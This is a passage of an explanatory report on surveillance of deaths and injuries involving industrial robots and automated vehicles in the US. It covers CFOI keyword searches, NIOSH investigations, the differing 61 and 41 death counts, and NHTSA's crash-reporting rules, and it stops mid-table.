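# Counting Deaths and Injuries Caused by Robots, Automated Vehicles and Other AI Systems

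## Who records deaths caused by machines, and what the records are for

Incident surveillance is the ongoing collection of reports of harmful events to count, describe and prevent them. In the United States, safety agencies have applied it to industrial robots for decades and to automated vehicles for about ten years. No single organization collects all the reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths at work, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, investigates some of those deaths in detail. Companies report certain vehicle crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an investigative agency with no regulatory power, examines a few of those crashes. For most other AI systems, the main public collections of incidents come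 from news reports.

Each of these bodies set up its records for its own purpose, and that purpose limits what anyone can later calculate from them. The earliest American cases already showed these limits.

### The first death, twice

In January 1979, the arm of a robot that retrieved parts in an automated storage system struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The robot kept running, and nobody found his body for another 30 minutes. The NIOSH study *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies this as the country's first robot-related death. Williams's widow sued Litton Systems, which had designed and built the storage system, and a jury awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and keep them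 out of the storage area unless the lock-out was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Justice Levin, 1989).

The second death also happened in Michigan, at a die-casting company. On July 21, 1984, a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience went inside the safety rail around a running robot, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, and the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next station heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The operator died five days later. In March 1985, *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report in the weekly bulletin of CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, called this the first documented robot-related death in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH".

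The die-casting death was not the first, because Williams had died more than five years earlier in the same state, and newspapers had reported the $10 million verdict in 1983. CDC's sentence was hedged enough to be literally true. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) repeated the claim with a different hedge, calling the death the first "publicly documented" one in the country, although Williams's death had already been the subject of a jury trial. NIOSH's 1985 bulletin does not mention the Ford case, even to exclude it, though one could argue that the Ford machine was not really a robot because it was part of a storage system.

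More likely, NIOSH had no regular way of hearing about Williams's death. The agency's programme for investigating single deaths began in 1982, three years after he died, and the national census of deaths at work began in 1992. Even the 1984 death reached NIOSH indirectly. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the county coroner voluntarily reported it to a project on deaths from consumer products, which passed work-related cases on to NIOSH. Without that report, a later death might have become the first documented case.

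Layne took the 1979 date from a publication of the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's own association, and not from a US death record. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists Williams as the first person killed by a robot anywhere, which can only mean the first that anyone has found. Even for this well-known death, Guinness gives the date as January 25, while Judge Sullivan, in an earlier appeal in the Litton case, gave January 26. A program that matched reports by exact date would count this death twice.

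### Counts and rates

A count of harm starts from a case definition, the written rule for which events to count. The harm rate is the number of events counted (the numerator) divided by the exposure (the denominator). Exposure is the amount of use or contact during which harm could have happened, such as miles driven or hours worked near a robot. Underreporting occurs when events that meet the case definition are not recorded, and the reporting fraction is the share of such events that are recorded.

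An invented example shows how much these can differ. A warehouse company defines a case as any injury that results from contact with a robot and needs a doctor. In the second year, it doubles the hours that people work near robots, installs better sensors, and replaces a long paper form with a short one that people fill in on a phone.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked near robots | 1 million | 2 million |
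| Injuries that meet the case definition | 40 | 50 |
| Reporting fraction | 25% | 40% |
| Injuries reported | 10 | 20 |
| Reported injuries per million hours | 10 | 10 |
| True injuries per million hours | 40 | 25 |

A journalist who sees only the reports will write that robot injuries have doubled. An analyst who divides the reports by the hours will find no change. In fact the harm rate has fallen by more than a third. The quantities fit together in one line:

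reports = harm rate × exposure × reporting fraction

The calculation gives 40 × 1 × 0.25 = 10 reports for the first year and 25 × 2 × 0.40 = 20 for the second. Nobody could work out the three factors from the number of reports alone, and in practice the company would know its hours and its reports but not the actual number of injuries, 40 in the first year and 50 in the second. If it also began to count cuts that needed only a plaster, reports would rise again even if nobody was hurt worse than before.

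Early figures on robots had the same problem. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish ratio of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, and a US car company that had 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years. According to CDC's bulletin, US workplaces had about 6,200 industrial robots in 1982. At the Swedish ratio, that many robots would produce roughly 155 accidents in a single year. The gap is wide enough to suggest that the two sources covered different kinds of accidents, or that a different share of accidents was reported to each, even though the car company owned only some of those robots, had fewer in earlier years, and may have had safer plants.

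### Four ways of collecting cases

The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI) aims to include every death from an injury at work in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs it with the states, whose staff compile each case from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. Layne notes that, in most cases, at least two documents must confirm that the death was related to work. The Bureau's *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, a chapter of its methods handbook, lists the census's purposes as tracking the number and types of deaths over time, finding unusually dangerous work, and showing which safety standards may need revision. The census covers employees, the self-employed and volunteers, but excludes deaths from illness or during ordinary commuting.

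CFOI counts a death if an injury contributed to it in any way, even if the injury was not the main cause. The 1984 death would have tested this rule had it happened after 1992. The medical examiner found no sign of crushing, and gave the cause of death as brain damage after the heart and breathing stopped. CFOI treats a heart attack as an illness unless an injury contributed to the death, so a clerk with only the death certificate might have left the operator out, but would have included him if they also had a description of the robot pressing on his chest.

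CFOI comes closest of the US records to meeting the requirements for calculating a rate, because it is meant to include every case that meets a published rule. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in it. It covers only people at work, so it excludes a child killed by a driverless car on the way to school.

Detailed investigation examines a few deaths to work out how each one happened. NIOSH does this through its Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme. After the 1984 death, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the agency sent an epidemiologist, a safety engineer and a mechanical engineer to the plant. They watched the robots run, filmed the site and interviewed managers, operators, the president of the union local and the rescue squads. They learned that the pole that trapped the operator was a safety device, which the company had installed to stop the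 robot's arm if it went out of control. No count would have included this detail. Five months after the death, NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) advised employers to fit gates that stop the robot when they open, to back them up with sensors, and to put barriers between robots and free-standing posts.

FACE investigators do not enforce safety rules or assign blame, and they depend on employers' cooperation. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which a driverless forklift at a water bottling company in Washington State sounded an alarm because something was in its way. A 45-year-old dock coordinator probably bent under the raised forks to pull off a piece of torn plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted and the forks came down. Schoonover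 and colleagues also explain that NIOSH learns about new robots from single cases like this one because injury records lack standard codes for robots, which makes it hard to establish how often such accidents happen.

FACE cannot fill that gap, because it chooses its cases. NIOSH's *Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program* lists robot-related deaths among its current priorities, along with tree care and tow-truck driving, so the share of robot cases in its files may grow because investigators are looking for them. The number of robot cases may also fall because there are too few investigators. Layoffs in 2025 affected about 90% of NIOSH staff, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*, before the government revoked the notices in January 2026. A drop in FACE cases would therefore not be evidence that factories had become safer.

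The NTSB works in a similar way on transport. Congress created it to investigate all civil aviation accidents but only "significant events" in other modes of transport (NTSB, 2024). Its files therefore cover nearly all civil aviation accidents but only a selected set of road accidents. The NTSB determines the probable cause of the accidents it investigates and often issues safety recommendations.

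Mandatory reporting makes companies responsible for finding cases. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. California separately requires companies that test these vehicles on its roads to report collisions. On January 23, 2026, a car operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency's defects office the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo said the child's injuries were minor.

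The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

The Waymo car had an ADS and nobody on board to supervise it. Ford's BlueCruise is driver assistance, and the NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which cars were using it. In both, the records showed no braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact. With an ADS, there may be no driver whose inattention could have contributed to a crash, so a total that mixes the two technologies is hard to interpret.

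Where no one has a duty to report, collectors rely on the news. Editors at the Responsible AI Collaborative build the AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly from news reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gathers such reports automatically. Both are meant to help people learn from past failures across every use of AI. The two Michigan deaths suggest that this method catches well-publicized deaths but can miss others. A collector reading newspapers in 1983 would have learned of Williams's death as soon as the jury returned its verdict, well before CDC published its mistaken claim of a "first". The same collector could easily have missed the death of a die-cast operator at a small company, which brought no record award.

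### Finding defects and measuring rates

NHTSA opened a defect investigation into the Santa Monica crash on January 28, the same day Waymo filed its report, the NTSB notes. It did not need a rate to act, because a defect investigator looks for a fault in a particular design, and one well-described case can be enough, as it was with the steel pole. It makes sense for such an investigator to collect suspicions early, accept duplicates and false alarms, and widen the rules when a new kind of fault appears.

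Those habits make it hard to calculate a rate. A rate requires counting every case that meets one fixed definition exactly once, and measuring exposure for the same machines in the same places over the same period. A crash report doesn't need to include the miles that the rest of the fleet drove without crashing. The BlueCruise investigations established that a driver and a driver-assistance system can both fail to react before a fatal impact, but two selected crashes aren't enough to estimate how often that happens per million miles.

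Even a census can change its definitions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics heavily revised its injury codes starting with its 2011 data, and it advises against comparing the circumstances of deaths since then with those of earlier deaths. Layne, who studied robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, had to recode the ones before 2011 by hand.

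## Deciding what counts as a robot death

Layne first had to identify the robot-related deaths in the census. This was harder than recoding the older deaths because there was no settled definition of a robot.

NIOSH's introduction *Robotics in the Workplace* describes robots as machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions, from driving a car to performing surgery. Read literally, that includes a dishwasher. Layne also cites a narrower definition of a robot as a programmable machine that uses computer algorithms to do complex tasks and can sometimes change what it does when its surroundings change. This probably excludes the dishwasher, but someone must still decide which tasks are complex. Layne expected any definition to need widening as new machines appeared, which suits engineers but makes it hard to keep a 26-year count consistent.

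### Searching a census that had no code for robots

Analysts can often avoid this problem by using source codes, which census staff assign to each death to identify the object or machine that produced the injury. The codes come from the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which had no separate code for robots. Surgical robots, for example, came under a catch-all code for medical, surgical and X-ray machinery, along with a lot of non-robotic equipment.

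Layne therefore searched the narratives, the short descriptions of each death that census staff write, for these terms:

- "robot" or "cobot" (a robot built to work next to people)
- "autonomous", "driverless" or "self-driven"
- "laser guided", "AGV" or "LGV" (abbreviations for vehicles that steer themselves around a factory or warehouse)
- "bionic" or "exoskeleton" (a robotic device that a worker wears)
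- "lifting arm", combined with "injection molding", "stamp press", "palletizer" or "die cast"

Searching for brand names would not have worked, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics removes proprietary information from the narratives. Layne read every narrative that the search returned and kept the 41 deaths that involved a robot. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of those narratives, and the other search terms found the remaining five. Layne then read the 41 again to record what kind of robot each one involved, whether it was moving under its own power, and whether anyone was doing maintenance on it.

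A search by source codes would have failed because the 41 deaths were spread across several groups of codes, each of which also includes deaths unrelated to robots. Thirteen were under metalworking, woodworking and special-material machinery, 11 under miscellaneous machinery and seven under vehicles. Five were outside the machinery and vehicle codes.

Layne thought the census had probably picked up most of the relevant deaths, citing a Michigan study in which deaths in manufacturing and deaths involving machinery were among the better recorded. The search was more likely to miss deaths, because it could find one only if someone had written one of the chosen words. Layne could then confirm the case only if the narrative had enough detail.

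### Applying the rules to hard cases

In one of Layne's hypothetical cases, a robot arm knocks a worker into a second machine, such as a press, which kills the worker. Layne would count this as a robot-related death, even though the robot was not the immediate cause. A coder looking for the object that produced the injury might well choose the second machine, so the death could count as robot-related in Layne's study but be coded elsewhere with the press as its source.

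Layne would also count a worker who falls from a height while servicing a robot, even if the robot is switched off and contributes about as much to the death as a roof does when a roofer falls. This rule makes sense for an agency that wants to protect maintenance workers, since the job exists only because the robot does. But it means that 41 is not the number of people whom robots struck or crushed. In 32 of the 41 cases, the narrative describes direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Someone who wanted only those deaths would report 32 from the same records and search, and would have to add that some of the other nine narratives may have left out the contact.

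A narrative can also contain the word "robot" without describing a robot-related death. Layne's rules exclude the death of a worker whose job included running a welding robot but who died in an unrelated fall from a ladder. A computer search alone would have included that death if the narrative mentioned the robot.

The rules are less helpful when it is unclear whether the machine is a robot. Schoonover and colleagues describe two workers in Washington State who were severely injured while using remote-controlled demolition machines, which are also known as demolition robots although a person steers them. One of the workers wore the controller at his waist and bumped it against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. If he had died, Layne's search would have found his case if the narrative used the words "demolition robot", but missed it if the narrative used "remote-controlled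 demolition machine" instead. If the search had found the case, Layne would still have had to decide whether a machine under a person's control is a robot, which the study's published rules don't cover.

The search could also miss deaths caused by drones. NIOSH includes drones among robots, and Layne discusses them at some length as a growing hazard, yet neither "drone" nor "unmanned" is among the search terms. If a drone had struck and killed a roofer in 2016, the death would have met the agency's definition of robot-related, but Layne would have found it only if the narrative also included a word such as "autonomous". In practice, the choice of search terms did much to determine which deaths were counted as robot-related.

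### What the 41 deaths had in common

The deaths were spread fairly evenly over time:

| Years | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 (six years) | 7 | 1.2 |
| 1998–2002 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2003–2007 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2008–2012 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2013–2017 | 9 | 1.8 |

Over the same period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017, according to Layne. But without figures on exposure to robots in the United States, the flat death count doesn't show that each robot became safer.

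Most of the deaths happened in places where robots had long been used. Thirty-two were in manufacturing, including 12 at makers of transportation equipment, and at least 29 were at employers with more than 100 workers. Ohio and Michigan, the two states with the most jobs in car and car-parts manufacturing, had six deaths each. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths (83%) and mobile ones for seven.

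The narratives mention maintenance in 24 cases and describe the task in 17 of them. Of those 17 workers, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. NIOSH's state partners have investigated similar deaths, including one Layne cites in which an injection molding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot, looking for tools left there after recent use. For traditional robots, Layne therefore advises keeping people out of the guarded area and, for any non-routine work, shutting off the power completely and locking it off.

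Layne's abstract describes 78% of the cases as robots "striking" the workers. This is the most quoted result, and Carr (2023), in a set of slides titled *Robotics research in other industries*, repeats it in that form. The 78% are the 32 deaths, of the 41, that involved direct contact with a robot under its own power. The official event codes, which describe how each injury happened, put 25 of the 41 deaths under being caught in running machinery and only five under being struck by an object. The machinery more often caught or crushed the worker, as in the 1984 death at the die-casting company, but an engineer who read only the abstract might design to prevent a swinging arm from hitting someone on the head.

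### How the narratives shape the results

Layne split the 26 years into halves, and the later deaths look different:

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-related deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Narrative gives the type of robot | 10 (52.6%) | 20 (90.9%) |
| Narrative mentions maintenance | 8 (42.1%) | 16 (72.7%) |

The staff who wrote the narratives left out details in the early years, so the bottom row doesn't show that maintenance deaths doubled. The omissions are clear from the row above it, which has nearly the same pattern even though every one of these robots must have been of some type. The Bureau greatly expanded the space for narratives in 2011, and Layne suggests that staff also became better at collecting details and that safety professionals were paying more attention to robots.

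If maintenance was really as common in the first half as in the second, it played a part in about 14 of the 19 early deaths instead of eight. That would raise the total involving maintenance from 24 to about 30, or from 59% to 73% of all the deaths. But maintenance may actually have become more common in these deaths, and the narratives don't show which explanation is right. Layne treats all such figures as lower bounds.

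Brief descriptions may also have made the total of 41 deaths too low. A description too brief to include the type of robot may also have left out the word "robot", and the search would then have missed the death. That would have happened more often in the 1990s, so deaths could have fallen even though the count stayed flat. Layne believes the search probably undercounted deaths, and names "manipulator", "effector" (the tool at the end of a robot's arm) and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) as terms that might have found more cases.

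Privacy rules removed more detail. Of the 30 deaths with a known type of robot, Layne could publish the type for only 17: six involved die-cast or injection-molding robots, four involved forklifts, four welders and three presses. The other 13 involved types with too few deaths to publish under the Bureau's disclosure rules. The smallest published group has three deaths, so if the rules hid only groups of one or two, the 13 deaths involved at least seven types of robot. Any new kind of robot that had killed one or two people would be among them, and readers of the study couldn't identify it.

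### Why NIOSH once counted 61

When NIOSH set up its Center for Occupational Robotics Research in 2017, it said it had used CFOI to identify 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) in the safety trade magazine ISHN. Layne, who worked for the same agency, later used the same census and found 41, despite covering two more years. Some of those 41 deaths may date from 2016 or 2017, so the count for 1992 to 2015 fell by at least 20.

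Neither the 2017 announcement, as ISHN reported it, nor any later NIOSH publication on robots cited here explains the difference. Layne doesn't mention the figure of 61. In a summary of the center's work, NIOSH promised a peer-reviewed article that would estimate robot-related deaths and discuss how hard they are to identify, a description that fits Layne's paper. The agency's introduction to robotics now gives 41, without mentioning the earlier figure.

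The published methods are consistent with several explanations. The 61 may have included cases whose narratives used "robot" only to describe the worker's job. Reading the narratives can remove many such cases. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), a later study of injuries, started with 2,399 claims that matched its search terms and rejected 1,323 of them, or 55%. If the 61 were unchecked search results, Layne would have needed to reject only about a third of them to reach 41.

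NIOSH may also have started with a broader idea of a robot, because Hongwei Hsiao, then co-director of its robotics center, is quoted in Business Insurance as including the remote-controlled demolition machines in Washington State among "robot-related incidents". The workers in those incidents survived, so they can't be among the 61.

Or the earlier search may have used more terms, perhaps including "manipulator" and the others that Layne regretted leaving out. The better count is 41 if the extra 20 deaths were false hits, but if they were real robot deaths that the newer study's shorter list of terms missed, 61 is closer to the truth.

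Outsiders can't easily check this, because Layne worked with restricted files that the Bureau shares with NIOSH under an agreement, and the paper doesn't say how many narratives the search returned or how many Layne rejected. Suresh and colleagues publish those numbers for Ohio. NIOSH could clear up much of the confusion by releasing the search terms behind the 61 and a tally of why the missing deaths dropped out, which would take perhaps a page and identify nobody. Until then, 41 is the better figure to cite because it at least has a published method, but anyone who cites it should also mention the 61.

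NIOSH and Carr also used the two figures to make different arguments. In 2017 NIOSH presented the 61 alongside a warning that robot-related deaths would "likely increase over time". Carr put the 41 under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record". Either claim may be right, but a count of deaths alone can't establish it.

### What has changed since 2017

A dedicated code for robots would end the dependence on search terms. Layne's 2023 paper described the Bureau of Labor Statistics as still "exploring" separate source codes for robots. By then the Bureau had finished a new version of OIICS. According to its *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, the revision dates from 2022 and applies to deaths and injuries from 2023 onwards.

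The Bureau of Labor Statistics' announcements don't make clear whether the new version has a separate code for robots, such as a welding robot in a car plant. The Bureau's 2020 *Request for Comment* on the draft gave drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of technologies that would get new codes, but did not mention robots. An analyst may now be able to use a code to find drone deaths that Layne's search terms would probably have missed. Anyone planning a count should check the current code list first.

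The new version also adds a standard code for what the worker was doing when injured, which the Bureau planned to use in CFOI. This would have helped Layne, because the share of deaths during maintenance would depend less on whether the narrative included that detail. But the new codes do not cover earlier deaths. Like the 2011 revision, this one breaks the series, so a count that used the new codes from 2023 would not continue Layne's unless someone also ran the old search on the new deaths and compared the results.

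The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths at work in 2024 and 5,283 in 2023. Layne's average of about 1.6 robot-related deaths a year would be roughly one in 3,200 of the 2024 total. No published count of robot-related deaths extends past 2017, and Suresh and colleagues still gave 41 as the national figure in 2026.

There have certainly been more. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, has a public database of the accidents it has investigated. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list five deaths between September 2022 and February 2024, but judging by their titles, they may not all count under Layne's rules. "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm" clearly qualifies. "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes" probably doesn't,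 given CFOI's rule on illness. "Employee Is Killed While Lubricating Machine Rollers" would qualify only if the rollers belonged to a robot or a robot pushed the worker into them. Adding the five to Layne's 41 would therefore be a mistake, and it would also mix two sources with different coverage.

NIOSH's robotics work continued, at least formally, after the upheaval of 2025. In mid-2026 the robotics center's web page still listed monitoring injury trends among its tasks and still cited Layne's study as its only count. The center planned to work with employers on the risks of particular robot applications, contribute to safety standards, and research how robots could prevent injuries, but its plans did not include an updated count of deaths. Its research goals came from a strategic plan that ended with the 2026 fiscal year. The agency was still producing research, though. Suresh and colleagues,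 most of whom work at NIOSH, submitted their Ohio study in November 2025, two months before the government revoked the layoff notices.

### Counting injuries as well as deaths

With fewer than two known deaths a year, researchers have turned to injuries, which are far more numerous. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the reports that employers must send to OSHA when an injury at work leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Suresh and colleagues used claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. Their results differ from Layne's in size and also in the kinds of robot involved:

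| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and years | US, 1992–2017 | US, 2015–2022 | Ohio, 2001–2020 |
| What they counted | Deaths | Accidents with a severe injury | Compensation claims |
| Total | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Stationary robots | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% (type unclear in 7%) |

Sanders and colleagues found 93 injuries in 77 robot accidents. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, and the 23 with mobile robots caused 27, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. Suresh and colleagues, summarizing this work, refer in one place to 77 incidents and in another to "77 robot-related injuries". This easy slip leaves out 16 injuries, which would matter to anyone comparing the result with a count of injured people.

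The larger share of mobile robots may reflect the later period, when warehouses had more of them. Mobile robots could also have a larger share of severe injuries than of deaths even in the same year, because a driverless cart that runs over a foot can easily break it without killing anyone.

In the Ohio study, Suresh and colleagues improved on Layne's search by including "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR", the terms that Layne had left out, and adding "drone", "teach pendant" (the handheld control used to program a robot) and misspellings such as "robto". Layne's paper mentions no second reader, but in the Ohio study three people independently graded every claim on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not robot-related". They accepted a claim if all three put it in the top two grades, and discussed the uncertain ones together.

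Their definition of a robot-related injury was also much wider. About a fifth of the claims (222) were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts or loading a machine that a robot tended. Another 114 were for falls, slips and trips. At least 202 claims involved a robot without power. Most of the injuries were minor, with 85% of claimants needing only medical care or missing no more than seven days of work.

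The Ohio study's abstract reports that 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms in collaborative applications, in a workspace shared with people. Suresh and colleagues counted welding, assembly and material handling as collaborative applications, and conventional industrial robots have done such jobs for decades, so the figure doesn't show that the new generation of cobots caused most of the injuries. Whether the robot was in a cage would be a better guide, but they couldn't tell for 55% of the claims.

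The claims also fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when many factories closed for a time.

Only one of the 1,076 claims was for a death. Layne had found six robot-related deaths in Ohio, but over a longer period that began in 1992, so some may have happened before 2001. The compensation records also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and most of the deaths in Layne's study occurred at big companies. The Ohio claims therefore mainly cover the part of the state's industry where deaths were least likely.

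Counts from other countries are also hard to compare with these. Suresh and colleagues list studies from Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland that do not all measure the same thing. The South Korean study by Kim, Lee and Kang (2021) covers manufacturing workers killed when machinery jammed or crushed them, a category that can include robots as well as many other machines. The German study by Gihleb and colleagues (2022) estimated how robots affected workers' overall health and linked exposure to robots with a 5% decline in disability. That estimate includes the effect of injuries avoided because robots took over dangerous jobs, which accident counts cannot capture.

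## Setting the rules for what must be reported: crashes of automated vehicles

In its Standing General Order, NHTSA defined in advance which automated-vehicle crashes must be reported and required companies to apply that definition to their own crashes. Analysts therefore don't have to search by keyword, as Layne did to find robots in records that weren't designed for identifying them. But the count depends on which crashes the companies hear about, and NHTSA has changed the rules twice since 2021 in ways that affect the totals.

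### How a crash becomes a record

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). They apply only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order, so car owners, independent dealers and unlisted companies have no duty to report. The order covered 108 companies at the start, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). These companies range from carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari to parts suppliers, chip designers and small robotics companies. A named company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

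A company's duty to report a crash begins when it has "notice" of it, meaning information from any source and in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the information, but it doesn't have to go looking for crashes. On the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that makers of privately owned Level 2 cars may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. It adds that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

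Deadlines also run from the date of notice, not the date of the crash. If a carmaker first learns of a January crash from a lawsuit in June, a report in June is on time. Totals for recent months can therefore keep rising long after they end.

A crash is any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Near misses don't count, but an automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. When a robotaxi brakes hard and the car behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi is involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed.

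The automated system must also have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch the system on counts too, even if it failed. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so the record includes crashes in which the driver took over well before impact. NHTSA's reason for the long window is that handing control between car and driver takes time, and drivers can be confused about which of them is in charge. The rule makes it harder for a company to leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. It also means a report doesn't establish that the system was driving when the crash happened, or that it was at fault.

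The last test is severity. For both ADS and Level 2 vehicles, a company must report within five calendar days if any of these happened:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
- an air bag deployed

These outcomes count for anyone in the crash, and an air bag deployment counts even if it was in the other car. A crash involving an ADS vehicle also requires a five-day report if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report the crash if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

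Waymo had to report the Santa Monica crash within five days because its car struck a pedestrian, and such crashes must be reported however minor the injuries. It filed the report on the last day allowed.

The extra rules for ADS make the ADS and Level 2 totals hard to compare. A crash must be reported if a driverless car scrapes a post, but not if a car using Level 2 assistance hits a wall and is towed away, provided that no air bag deployed and nobody went to hospital.

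### Counting crashes instead of reports

One crash can produce several rows in NHTSA's public files. After a five-day report, the company must file an update if it learns something new about certain items, including the worst injury, whether the system was in use, and the crash narrative. A second company must report the same crash if it has materially different information.

NHTSA adds identifiers that help readers recognize multiple reports of the same crash. Each report has a Report ID, which stays the same when the company updates the report, and a Report Version, which changes. A Same Incident ID links reports from different companies about one crash. If a robotaxi operator files a report and two updates, and the developer of the driving software files its own report, the data will have four rows and two Report IDs for one crash.

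An analyst should keep only the latest version of each report, count the distinct Same Incident IDs, then check by hand any reports without one. NHTSA warns that the IDs can be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Outsiders can't fully redo the matching of reports to crashes, because the public files give only the month of each crash and leave out the last six characters of the identification number.

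### Three versions of the order

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed in August, but it only moved the reports to a new website. The versions of 2023 and 2025 made larger changes:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | June 29, 2021 | May 15, 2023 | June 16, 2025 |
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, then an update on day 10 | One day, then an update on day 10 | Five days |
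| Air bag only | One day, then an update on day 10 | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only | One day, then an update on day 10 | Five days | Five days for ADS, no report for Level 2 |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, for any injury or damage | Monthly, for any injury or damage | Monthly, with the $1,000 threshold |
| Two companies know of one crash | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless their information differs |
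| Month with nothing to report | Empty report, by custom | Empty report, by rule | No report |

*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the automated-driving industry had sought the slower deadline for crashes that involved only a tow-away or an air bag. The industry had complained about having to report minor incidents in which an automated vehicle needed towing, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the crash's severity. The 2023 version of the order also added the rule on failed attempts to switch a system on.

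The third amendment, in 2025, changed the count more. It added the $1,000 threshold, removed most duplicates and empty reports, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away. NHTSA designed the threshold mainly to filter out minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS vehicle.

The threshold also changed how the rules treat minor injuries. Earlier versions required a monthly report of any ADS crash with "personal injury or property damage", according to NHTSA's (2021) request for approval of the order. The monthly report now depends on damage alone. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report of a car in Atlanta hitting the back of a Waymo vehicle stopped at a red light. A passenger alleged a moderate injury but did not go to hospital, and Waymo filed the crash as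 a monthly one. If the damage had been $900, the order would not have required a report, despite the injury. NHTSA's 2026 notice suggests that any such crash with an injury still needs a report, but under the order's own wording an injury makes a crash reportable only if it leads to a trip to hospital.

### The same crashes under the old and new rules

An invented example shows how much the third amendment can reduce the number of reports. A robotaxi operator uses driving software from another company, and NHTSA has named both. The fleet has the same 20 crashes in each of two years, one under the 2023 rules and one under the 2025 rules. Both companies hear of every crash, have the same information and learn nothing new later. In two months of each year, there are no crashes or updates.

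| Type of event | Crashes per year | Reports, 2023 rules | Reports, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger goes to hospital | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Vehicle needs towing, nobody hurt | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Another car hits the robotaxi, $4,000 damage | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Robotaxi scrapes a post, $300 damage | 4 | 8 | 4 |
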